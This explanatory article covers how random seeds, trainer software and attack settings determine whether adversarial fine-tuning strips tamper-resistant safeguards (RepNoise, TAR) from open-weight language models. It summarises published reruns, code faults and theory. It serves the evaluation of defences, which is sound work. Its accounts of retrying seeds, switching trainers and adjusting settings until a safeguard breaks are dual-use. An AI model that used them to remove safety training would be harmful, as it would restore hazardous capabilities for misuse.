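# How the tamper resistance of open-weight language models varies with the random seed

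## Safeguards in released weights and the role of the random seed

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its trained parameters, or weights, are public. Some developers train such models to make their safeguards survive deliberate tampering. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated published attacks on two safeguarded models and found that the same attack on the same model can fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second, even with identical data and settings. The attempts differ only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices.

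A safeguard here is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or lack hazardous knowledge. Tamper resistance is how well the effects of that training survive deliberate changes to the weights. Commercial chatbots also rely on many other protections, most of which stop working once the weights are public.

### What the developer gives up on release

A company that serves a model over the internet can screen requests and answers with separate filter programs, monitor accounts for misuse and close them, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. It can do this because the traffic passes through its own machines. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own hardware and can leave out any filter that came with it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters trivial to disable, and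 add that nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. They compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted an update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

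The only safeguards that remain are those the developer trained into the weights. But weights are numbers in a file, and the methods that add a safeguard can also remove it. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a released model to remove its safeguards. The attacker collects example texts, such as harmful questions with compliant answers, or documents from the field that the model should know nothing about. A training program feeds these through the model in small batches. For each batch, it computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the example text a low probability, and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is one step. A few steps are enough to undo ordinary refusal training, according to several earlier studies that Qi and colleagues cite, which is why researchers are developing sturdier safeguards.

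Whether an attack has succeeded depends on how success is defined. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, count an attack as successful once the model's score on a harm measure passes a threshold that the defender has chosen. On their definition, a defence works if attackers would need more training steps than their budget allows. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, add a second condition, that the model must stay capable, so an attack fails if the model writes harmful text but has lost its fluency or general usefulness. They also stress that the developer commits to one defence before release, and the attacker then inspects the weights and chooses the data, the settings and the length of training in response.

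*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that this attacker has full access to the weights but a modest budget, such as 500 training steps, because anyone able to spend a large share of the original training cost could build an unsafeguarded model from scratch. The paper considers only fine-tuning, not prompts that trick a model into answering. Qi and colleagues compare claims of this kind to the ratings of residential safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. This is useful to know, but it gives no assurance about a longer attack.

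### Representation Noising

Most of the evidence on seeds concerns two defences from 2024. The first is Representation Noising (RepNoise), by Rosati and colleagues. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. These activations are the model's internal representation of the text. Rosati and colleagues argue from earlier studies that common safety training leaves the representations of harmful material in place and only teaches the model to avoid using them, so a little fine-tuning makes the model use them again. RepNoise targets the representations themselves.

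The training data consist of harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a harmless one such as a refusal. At every step the training program computes three quantities. *K* is the loss on the harmless answers, which stays low while the model keeps its ordinary abilities. *H* is the loss on the harmful answers. *N* measures how far the activations for harmful text, layer by layer, lie from random draws out of a bell-shaped distribution. The program then changes the weights so as to minimise

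*K* + α*N* − β*H*

where α and β are fixed numbers that set how much the second and third terms count. Lowering the total therefore means keeping *K* low, moving harmful representations towards noise, and making harmful answers less probable. In practice *H* can grow large enough to swamp the rest, so the implementation subtracts its logarithm. It also masks the question, which the harmful and the harmless answer have in common, so that the noise falls on the harmful answer alone.

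The case for the noise term is that a later layer can use only what earlier layers pass on. If the activations for harmful text look like noise whatever the text was, they hold little information for fine-tuning to build on. Raising *H* without the noise term can leave the harmful material intact in the lower layers and suppress it only near the output, and the reported results fit this account. Rosati and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. In the strongest attack of their main comparison, the harmfulness score (explained below) rose from 0.05 to 0.73 without any defence. It reached 0.77 with *K* and *H* alone, and 0.12 with all three terms. When they held the first ten layers fixed during the defence training, the protection disappeared.

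These differences are striking, but the main results all come from a single seed, 42. Rosati and colleagues also report that the defence failed under more aggressive training and under an attack with harmful questions from a different collection, which brought the score to 0.74.

### Tampering Attack Resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues developed the second defence, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They mainly use it to remove expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons from a model. TAR has two stages.

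In the first, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a method they call Random Mapping, which is closely related to RepNoise. It assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations on texts from the restricted field point towards those vectors. A second loss term preserves ordinary language ability on other texts. Random Mapping alone reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to 27.3%, about the level of guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 61.6%.

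The second stage trains the model against simulated attackers. In simplified notation, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ · E[ *T*(attack(θ)) ] + μ · *K*(θ)

The term attack(θ) stands for the weights a simulated attacker gets by fine-tuning from θ. *T* is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still lacks the knowledge. E is the average over attacks drawn at random from a set the developer has prepared. *K* again measures how well the model keeps its ordinary abilities, this time before any attack, and includes a penalty if its activations on harmless text drift from their values after the first stage. The numbers λ and μ weigh protection against usefulness; for biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

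In each round of this training, the program draws an attack from the set and runs it for 64 steps from the current weights, computing *T* at points along the way. It then needs a correction to the pre-attack weights that will lower *T* after the attack. Calculating this correction exactly would require tracing the effect of each change through every step of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to θ, so that the correction computed at the attacked weights applies directly to the original ones. The program then adds the correction for *K* and updates θ. Training the hazardous-knowledge models takes 750 rounds.

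The choice of *T* mattered a good deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, but the trained model's loss spiked in the first few simulated steps and then the attacker recovered. They switched to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. In this version, *T* is low when the attacked model is close to guessing, and the simulated attacker made no progress at any step.

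Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, each with three seeds, the biology version of TAR averaged 35.2% on the hazardous-knowledge test, compared with 70.5% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The safeguard also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted field from 67.3% to 54.7%. Qi and colleagues tested a released TAR model on a wider range of tasks and found that its score on a set of school mathematics problems had dropped from 74.4% to 4.8%. RepNoise lowers scores far less on the benchmarks in its own paper, typically by a percentage point or two.

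Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen tamper-resistance defences into two groups. The first, which includes RepNoise and TAR, tries to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. The second lets the model learn it but makes the model's general capability collapse in the process. The researchers point out that all fifteen rely on limited assumptions about the attacker. For TAR, the assumed attack is a fine-tuning run of 64 steps.

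### Two scores

Judging an attack requires a post-attack score, a measurement of the model after fine-tuning ends. RepNoise and TAR use different scores, so their numbers are not comparable.

To score RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues trained a small classifier on BeaverTails, a collection of 333,963 question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled as safe or unsafe, with the unsafe ones in 14 categories such as animal abuse and violent crime. After an attack, they asked the model 300 harmful questions it had not seen in training, used the classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was harmful, and averaged the estimates. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but a successful attack on an undefended model scores about 0.75, which is the practical maximum. The classifier's ratings agreed fairly well with those of a GPT-4o-mini judge (a rank correlation of 0.77).

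A low score can mean either that the model still refuses or that the attack has wrecked it. In a series of attacks at different strengths, Rosati and colleagues obtained several scores of exactly 0.00 from models whose output was no longer fluent, and they marked those scores accordingly. Both outcomes frustrate the attacker, but a wrecked model may only show that the attack was poorly executed.

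TAR's score is accuracy on WMDP, the *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* benchmark. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge rather than asking for dangerous instructions, on the assumption that a model without this expertise will lack the hazardous knowledge too. A successful attack is easiest to tell from a failed one in biology, because an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 70.5% there, some 45 points above guessing, but only 47.8% in chemistry and 46.4% in cybersecurity.

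A WMDP score near 25% is weaker evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge than it looks. The standard procedure compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D and takes the highest, without having the model write an answer. Qi and colleagues put the same questions to the first released TAR model in its usual chat format, and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out the letter from what it wrote. Accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45% without any fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their training data, where material from the restricted field had slipped into the set meant to preserve harmless abilities. Their retrained second version no longer shows the jump.

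### What a seed can change

Computers produce random numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the seed, so reusing a seed repeats the sequence. Changing the seed gives an unrelated sequence. A seed's value doesn't indicate how much it will favour an attack, and the only way to find out is to try it. An attack configuration is the set of choices an attacker fixes apart from the seed, such as the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. A run is one execution of a configuration with one seed.

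The most important random choice in a run is usually the order of the data. Training programs shuffle the examples before dividing them into batches, and since each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, a different order produces a different sequence of weights.

Another source of randomness arises when the attacker trains an adapter instead of the whole model. The common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds pairs of small matrices to them. One matrix in each pair normally starts at zero and the other at random values determined by the seed. Fine-tuning the full model adds no new weights, so it lacks this source of randomness. Dropout, if the training program uses it, is a third source. It switches off a random selection of activations at each training step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them.

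All of these alter the model that the run produces, whereas sampling answers alters only the measurement. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, and if a program draws from them at random, the same model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Asking more questions, or asking each one several times, averages out this variation. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, eliminates it. The standard WMDP procedure does not have this variation because it compares the probabilities of the four answer letters.

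Training runs with the same seed can still differ. Graphics processors add numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and these differences can grow over hundreds of training steps.

Changing the seed also has no effect unless the program uses it. The original attack code for RepNoise did not shuffle the data and used greedy decoding, so according to Qi and colleagues it had no randomness, and running it with ten different seeds would have given the same result each time. The problem with TAR was subtler. Tamirisa and colleagues had set seeds for their attacks, but a component of the Hugging Face software overrode them with a default value. As a result, their test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in the defence training.

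### Attack seed and defence seed

The developer and the attacker train the model at different times, each with their own seed. The attack seed governs the random choices in the attacker's fine-tuning. Every attacker draws a new one, and can draw again after a failure and keep the best result. The developer cannot control this seed, a point that Qi and colleagues put first in their checklist for evaluating defences. A given attack configuration therefore has a success probability against a given model, which is the chance that one run with a fresh attack seed passes a preset threshold of harm while the model stays capable.

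The defence seed controls randomness in the developer's own training. In RepNoise, it can affect the order of the batches and the noise used as the target. In TAR, it can also affect the random vectors in the first stage and the choice of simulated attacks in the second. Once the developer publishes a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, the seed's effect is fixed and every attacker starts from the same file. Before publishing, the developer can train with several defence seeds, test each checkpoint and release the one that best resists tampering.

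Repeating an attack with many seeds against one checkpoint shows how safe that checkpoint is, while repeating the defence training with many seeds shows how reliably the method produces a safe one. If an experiment changes both seeds at once, its results cannot show whether an attack succeeded because of the attack seed or the defence seed.

Rosati and colleagues mention that RepNoise withstood longer and stronger attacks with a seed of 17 than with a seed of 7, and give this sensitivity as their reason for not reporting averages over seeds. They do not specify whether the seed was for the defence or the attack. It was more likely for the defence, since the original attack code had no randomness of its own, though a seed may also have determined which BeaverTails examples the program drew for the attack.

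## Repeating the same attack on released safeguarded models

Qi and colleagues attacked one published RepNoise checkpoint and one published TAR checkpoint five times per configuration, changing only the attack's random seed. Some runs left the safeguard largely in place, while others brought the model's score close to that of a model that never had a safeguard.

They took their attacks from the papers that introduced the two defences, and the TAR paper offered plenty to choose from.

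### What the developers of TAR tested

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biology version of their model, each consisting of 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The attacks differ in the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into a change of the weights), the learning rate (which scales the size of each change), the batch size, the training texts, and whether the attacker trains the whole model or a LoRA adapter. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the team ran 24 attacks because they had no comparably good collection of texts that hadn't been used to train the defence.

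The table gives the average accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions after these attacks, in per cent. Guessing scores 25.

| Restricted field | No safeguard | Best of four other methods | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 |

All the other methods left the score less than ten points below that of the unprotected model, so TAR's lead is large. But an average over many attacks can hide some that completely defeated the safeguard. If six of the 26 biology attacks had fully restored the score and the other 20 had left it at the level of random guessing, the average would be 35.5%, almost exactly the reported figure. The actual results don't divide so cleanly, but some of the attacks did work.

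The version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined listed 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. They objected that 20 of the 28 fine-tuned on the same biology texts with slightly different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeated the safeguard. Averaging over all 28 attacks gives those two a combined weight of one in fourteen, although an attacker could choose to use one of them. The revised list of 26 attacks has a similar mix.

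Tamirisa and colleagues themselves report the weakness to LoRA, along with a weakness to some learning rates that the defence training had not covered. They expect that developers can close such gaps by adding the successful attack to the simulated ones. For example, an attack that combines harmless and hazardous texts in sequence had broken earlier versions of TAR. Adding a 64-step version of this attack to the defence training lowered the average biology score across two attacks of this type from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average across all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%.

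This is good evidence that patching works for attacks the developer has already found. However, the test list is not independent of the defence. The team added some attacks to the list because those attacks had broken an earlier version, and then trained against at least one of them. A new attack would not have influenced the training in this way.

Where TAR kept the hazardous-knowledge score low after an attack, the model's accuracy on harmless subjects was also low, a limitation that Tamirisa and colleagues mention in their appendix. Many failed attacks on TAR therefore leave a damaged model rather than a useful one that lacks a single field of knowledge. The team consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. They concede that it could also hurt honest users, whose fine-tuned models may perform poorly if their training data accidentally includes some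 restricted material.

### RepNoise with the data shuffled

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues repeated six attack configurations from the main evaluation by Rosati and colleagues, combining three learning rates with either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples. The original code never shuffled the examples, so each published score comes from a single data order, and an attacker could use a different one.

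Qi and colleagues reran the attack with the released checkpoint and the original code, settings, data and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to turn shuffling on. They ran every configuration with five seeds on both the RepNoise model and the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat, for 30 runs per model.

At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise runs scored almost as high as the undefended model did after the same attack. An attacker whose first attempt failed could have reached that score by rerunning the attack a few times. The scores Rosati and colleagues published were accurate and fell within the range of the five runs, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs.

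A further check links this spread to the order of the data. With the randomness switched off again, the original code reproduced the published scores, which would be hard to explain if rounding differences on the graphics processors alone could change the result.

For each configuration, Qi and colleagues plot the average, lowest and highest of five scores, but not the individual scores. The plots show that at least one of the five runs scored close to the undefended model, but not how many did.

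Tamirisa and colleagues had already found RepNoise weak in their own tests. They fine-tuned a RepNoise model with five attack configurations, using harmful conversations from a different collection, and it then complied with 74.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test. An ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 72.5% after the same attacks. The comparison is rough because the two models have different origins, but it shows no sign of protection. A version of TAR for refusals did only somewhat better, complying with 63.9%. Qi and colleagues left that version out of their reruns because its own developers had reported a marginal effect.

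While working with the RepNoise code, they also found three faults in it:

- The attack computed its loss on the questions and on padding, the filler tokens that bring all texts in a batch to the same length, as well as on the harmful answers.
- Of the test questions, which were supposed to be new to the model, 75.3% also appeared in the data for the defence training and the attack.
- BeaverTails contains some questions several times with conflicting labels, and the code took single labels at face value where a majority vote would have been safer.

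The seed reruns kept all three faults so that only the shuffling would differ. The fault in the loss probably weakened the attack, because part of each step went into predicting filler. The effect of the overlap is harder to judge, because it could have helped the defence, which had trained on many of the test questions, but the attack had trained on them too.

Qi and colleagues built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a new test set of 699 questions, with no overlap between them or with the defence's training data. Using their own attack code, they found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one, so data overlap doesn't explain why the defence fails.

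### Fifteen runs against TAR

The TAR code needed a fix before anyone could repeat its attacks with different seeds. A Hugging Face component overrode the chosen seed and could also replace the random data order with a fixed one. Qi and colleagues avoided both problems by shuffling the data before passing it to that component.

They then took three of the original configurations that fine-tune the whole model, and ran each with five seeds for 1,000 steps. They attacked the second released biology checkpoint, as TAR's developers had requested. Before any attack, it scored about 25% on the biology questions. According to the original paper, two of the three attacks had failed outright and the third had reached about 45%. In the reruns, each configuration's best run passed 60%. The undefended model scores about 70%.

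As with RepNoise, the published figures lay within the range of the reruns, but they may not have been typical. One of the configurations that failed in the original paper adds a short warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training. Qi and colleagues describe this configuration's results as highly variable and say that it can occasionally fail, so the published failure may have been the less common outcome.

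The older figures probably describe a different set of weights from the new ones, because the developers released the second checkpoint only after Qi and colleagues had finished evaluating the first. This complicates comparisons between the old and new figures, but it doesn't affect the spread among the five new runs, which all started from the same file.

Fine-tuning on biology texts could also restore the model's accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, but again only with certain configurations and seeds.

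A single run that recovers most of the knowledge shows that the safeguard can fail against that attack, however many other runs fail. The reruns are much weaker evidence of how often the attack succeeds, since one success in five runs is consistent with a true probability of a few per cent or of more than half. Estimating that probability also requires a count of the runs that passed a threshold fixed in advance, which the published results don't include.

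They also do not include general capability scores for the attacked models. A model that answers 60% of expert biology questions correctly has clearly kept some of its abilities. But the TAR checkpoint was already poor at school mathematics before the attack, and it is unclear whether a successful run also repairs that damage, which matters to someone who wants a capable assistant and not just a high test score.

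Repeating the attacks took little compute. Qi and colleagues ran each attack on RepNoise with the original code on one graphics processor and each attack on TAR on four. By their rough estimate, an attack on RepNoise with 1,000 examples takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 1,000-step attack on TAR takes between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 9 × 10¹⁷. Five attempts take five times as much compute, which is a small obstacle for anyone who can run the first.

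### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the finding. After correcting the seed problem, they ran one 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders and saw the same variability. In the revised paper, they plot the loss on hazardous texts for each run. The loss plateaus at a high level in all five runs for the first 500 steps, meaning that the attack makes little progress. After that, the losses diverge.

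In their revision, they therefore claim only that TAR holds consistently across data orders for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks, and that its resistance at 1,000 steps can vary. All the averages in the table above come from this revision.

This is consistent with the reruns, because Qi and colleagues ran every attack on TAR for 1,000 steps. The defence trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps and generally withstood real ones almost eight times as long. But the attacker decides when to stop. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps doubles the compute for an attack that needed little to begin with, so a safeguard that becomes unreliable between those lengths offers limited protection.

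The evidence for consistency up to 500 steps also has gaps. The plot of the five repeats covers only one attack configuration and shows the loss, not accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions. For the other configurations, the paper gives averages over three seeds. If two runs ended at 25% accuracy and one at 60%, the average would be about 37%, which looks like a modest weakening of the safeguard even though one of the three attacks largely succeeded.

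Elsewhere in the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues plot one 1,000-step attack on a TAR model in which the loss never falls below 7. The same attack broke a model protected by LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, in fewer than 20 steps. The five repeats show that one run is not enough to prove that the TAR safeguard lasts for 1,000 steps.

### The same attack in different software

An attack configuration doesn't specify the trainer, the program that carries out the fine-tuning. RepNoise and TAR each came with a trainer written by its developers. Qi and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, kept the same checkpoints, data and listed settings, and again ran each attack five times.

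The rebuilt attacks generally succeeded more often and varied less between seeds on both RepNoise and TAR. On RepNoise, they made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

In the RepNoise comparison, more than the trainer changed. The rebuilt attack computed its loss on the harmful answers alone, which removed one of the faults described above. The researchers also sampled the attacked model's answers to the test questions, whereas the original code used greedy decoding. Either change could have affected the scores, so the result doesn't show how much the trainer contributed. The TAR comparison isolates the trainer's effect better, because its score involves no sampling and the rebuilt attack computed its loss on the whole text, as the original did, apart from padding.

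The success probability also depends on the attack software. Some of the runs in the original evaluations probably failed more because of fragile attack code than because of the defence. A developer who tests with such code will see a mixture of successes and failures and may mistake it for partial protection, while an attacker with a standard trainer is more likely to succeed on any given run. Qi and colleagues therefore advise developers to evaluate defences with widely used, well-tested attack software, as well as to try several seeds and report the worst result for the defence.

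Small changes to the attack settings had a similar effect. Qi and colleagues noticed that the loss rose suddenly at the start of some attacks on TAR, so they modified one of the original configurations to avoid this. The new configuration used about the same amount of computing and recovered most of the biology score with every seed they tried, even in the original code. The score was higher still with their own code.

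Fine-tuning on the harmless biology texts that TAR's developers had used to preserve ordinary abilities could also restore much of the hazardous-knowledge score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour, in an experiment that the researchers again repeated five times. They conclude that both defences had left the harmful information in the model and made it harder to reach. Tamirisa and colleagues found a smaller effect when they fine-tuned TAR on economics texts, which raised its hazardous biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

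### A second test of TAR

In a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR both by fine-tuning the whole model and by training only a small number of weights. TAR made the model harder to tamper with than a model without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed under some initialisations and fail under others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because a single failure of the safeguard is enough for someone to misuse the model.

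The abstract of the thesis gives no scores or number of runs for this result, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often the attacks succeed. It also does not define "initialisations". For an adapter such as LoRA, the word would normally mean the random starting values of the new matrices. An attack that trains the whole model has no such values, so there the word may just mean different seeds. If the variation did come from adapters, the full-model reruns by Qi and colleagues could not have detected its source.

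In either case, the thesis strengthens the evidence for TAR but adds nothing on RepNoise. The thesis and the earlier reruns cover only these two defences, and the reruns tested them on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Results could vary more between seeds, or hardly at all, for a defence that works differently or for the same defence on a much larger model.

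## Why runs of one attack end differently

Fine-tuning gives slightly different results with every seed, even on a model without a tamper-resistant safeguard. The attacks on TAR stand out because the same configuration could fail with one seed and largely succeed with another. Two explanations seem plausible. One, from an analysis of attacks on TAR, is that training is unstable in its first steps, so some seeds damage the model before it can learn anything. The other is that the safeguard leaves the model on a plateau, where harmful training makes almost no progress, and that runs with different seeds leave the plateau at different times. This second explanation draws on a theory of slow training that was not developed to explain differences between seeds.

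### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters for models with ordinary safety training or none. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two mostly harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 pairs of instructions and answers from each. They ran every combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and had another language model judge which ones the checkpoint had fulfilled.

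The seed made the largest difference for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in all four combinations of model and data, so the seed changed only the size of the effect.

Some of the gap between 0.73 and 0.82 probably comes from the measurement, because the models sampled their answers at random. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its score varied. As a rough estimate, if a model has a 78% chance of fulfilling each of 440 requests, sampling alone gives its score a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and the highest and lowest of five scores will typically be four or five points apart. The true spread is probably smaller, since a real model fulfils some requests nearly every time and refuses others nearly every time. But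 the nine-point gap is also the widest of twenty (four combinations at five epochs each), and chance tends to enlarge the widest of many gaps.

Fraser and colleagues trained on harmless data, so their results are only loosely comparable with those for TAR and RepNoise. Qi and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because they repeated the RepNoise attacks on the undefended model. But successful attacks all end near the practical maximum of the harmfulness score, so their scores cannot differ much. A narrow spread on an undefended model may only mean that every run was long enough for the attack to succeed.

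### Failed runs of BERT

Researchers saw large differences between seeds before tamper-resistant safeguards existed, when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to classify text. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) trained the 340-million-parameter version of BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds.

To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a small final layer with random starting weights. Dodge and colleagues used one seed for this layer and another for the order of the data. They tried every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on the three smaller tasks, and of 15 of each kind on the largest. On two of the tasks, the runs split into those that learned the task and those that did about as well as always giving the most common answer. With the worst seeds, a run was more likely to fail in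 this way than to learn.

In RTE, one of these tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When both seeds varied, the standard deviation of accuracy on RTE was 6.9 percentage points. When the final layer's starting weights were fixed and only the data order varied, the standard deviation still averaged 6.6 points. The BERT results show that data order, the main thing a seed changes in a full-model attack, can be enough to determine whether a run succeeds or fails.

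The standard deviation was only 0.28 points on the largest task, which has 67,000 training examples, compared with 2,500 for RTE. Many researchers concluded that small datasets make fine-tuning unstable. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow tested this in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and training on each with 25 seeds. Far more runs failed than on the full datasets. But when they trained on the small datasets for as many steps as on the full ones, only one of the 75 runs failed. The small datasets had caused failures because three passes through them meant fewer training steps.

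Mosbach and colleagues then found that in ten failed runs on RTE, the loss stayed near 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving each of two answers a probability of one half. Training calculates each step from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. In the failed run they examined layer by layer, the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, so those layers received hardly any training signal. A successful run also began with small gradients, but they started to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

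Restoring an optimiser correction that the usual BERT recipe had left out made the first steps smaller, which made training much more stable. Training for longer at a lower learning rate also worked. So a bad start and a long flat stretch in the loss can be parts of the same failure, and evidence for one does not rule out the other.

Among the runs that did learn, models with almost the same training loss generalised differently from the same data, so their accuracy on new examples varied. Such differences probably also account for some of the variation in post-attack scores, whatever causes the larger differences.

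### Instability in the first steps

Qi and colleagues traced the sudden rise in loss at the start of some attacks on TAR to extremely large gradients. They suspect that these gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights and break the model before the attack makes progress. Their redesigned attack started more steadily and succeeded with every seed. The sudden rise largely disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

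This fits TAR's training objective, which favours models that perform close to chance after a simulated attack. A model that breaks as soon as someone fine-tunes it meets that objective just as well as one that has lost the knowledge.

A training step can increase the loss if it is too large. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is ½σ*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0. Here σ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The slope at *w* is σ*w*, so a step with learning rate η changes *w* to (1 − ησ)*w*. If ησ is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. If ησ is 3, each step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. The same learning rate can therefore lower one model's loss but raise the loss of another model whose curvature is higher.

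In a model with billions of weights, the first few batches determine where such overshooting leads. Two data orders start with different examples and so produce different gradients. If the steps are far too large, the two runs can end up with very different weights, and one may still be able to train while the other produces nonsense. This would explain why the seed matters so much, but Qi and colleagues did not show it directly, because the loss and gradient curves they discuss compare attack configurations. Testing it would require comparing runs of one configuration to see whether the seeds with the most unstable starts are also the ones that fail.

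The redesigned attack doesn't isolate the effect of the first few steps either, because it also changed the size of the steps later in training. It was also tested on just one TAR checkpoint. Qi and colleagues conclude only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" instability in the first few steps.

Adam, the type of optimiser used in these attacks, divides a running average of recent gradients by a measure of their recent size, so a gradient a thousand times larger than usual does not produce a step a thousand times larger. But it does raise the divisor, which with common settings takes hundreds of steps to come down again, and until then gradients of normal size produce only tiny steps. Unless the program caps the gradients, an explosion at the start could therefore keep the attack from changing the weights much for a long period. The loss curve would look like a plateau even though the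 cause was an unstable start. Recording the step sizes in failed runs would show whether this happens.

### A plateau around the released weights

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, present a defence called BECON and a mathematical argument for why it should slow an attack down. The argument uses these quantities:

- *G* is the gap between the current loss on the attacker's data and the lowest loss that any weights could reach. An attack has to close this gap.
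- *g* is the size of the gradient of that loss, or how steep the slope is at the current weights.
- η is the learning rate.
- σₘₐₓ and σₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. With many weights, the loss can bend sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another.
- κ is the ratio σₘₐₓ/σₘᵢₙ, called the condition number. It is large when the loss has the shape of a long, narrow valley.

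Earlier defences of this kind tried only to make κ large. They relied on a standard result that, with a suitable fixed learning rate, each step multiplies the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones by at most 1 − 1/κ. With a κ of 10,000, up to 95% of the squared distance could remain after 500 steps. But the result gives only a minimum speed, so a large κ does not ensure slow training. An attack can go much faster, for example if the weights need to move mainly along the steep directions.

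A developer needs a limit on how fast the attack can go. Nguyen and colleagues derive one. In their proof, a single step from *G*ₜ to *G*ₜ₊₁ satisfies

*G*ₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ *G*ₜ − *c* *g*ₜ²

where *t* counts the steps and *c* stands for (η − 1/(κσₘₐₓ))(1 − 1/κ²), a number somewhat smaller than the learning rate. This form applies when κ is above 2 and η lies between 1/(κσₘₐₓ) and 2/σₘₐₓ. They derive a similar bound for smaller learning rates.

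With κ = 10,000, at least 86% of the gap would remain after 500 steps if the gradient term were negligible. But that term subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the gradient, so when the gradient is large, the bound permits a large drop in a single step, however large κ is. To hold the attack back, a developer therefore has to keep the gradients small as well, as they are on the plateau.

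A small gradient could also mean that the attack has nearly finished, because gradients shrink near the harmful optimum too. Nguyen and colleagues address this with a second inequality, *G* ≤ *g*²/(2σₘᵢₙ), which limits the remaining gap *G* for a gradient of size *g*. Suppose *g* is 0.1. If σₘᵢₙ is 1, the gap can be at most 0.005, so the model is almost as harmful as the data can make it. If σₘᵢₙ is 0.001, the gap can be as large as 5, and the model may still be far from that point. A plateau far from the harmful optimum is possible only if the loss is nearly flat in some direction.

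At each training step, BECON estimates how much a small move along the harmful gradient would lower the harmful loss, and it changes the weights to make that drop smaller. Further terms raise an estimate of the largest curvature and lower an estimate of the smallest. Ordinary training on refusals keeps the model in a safe region.

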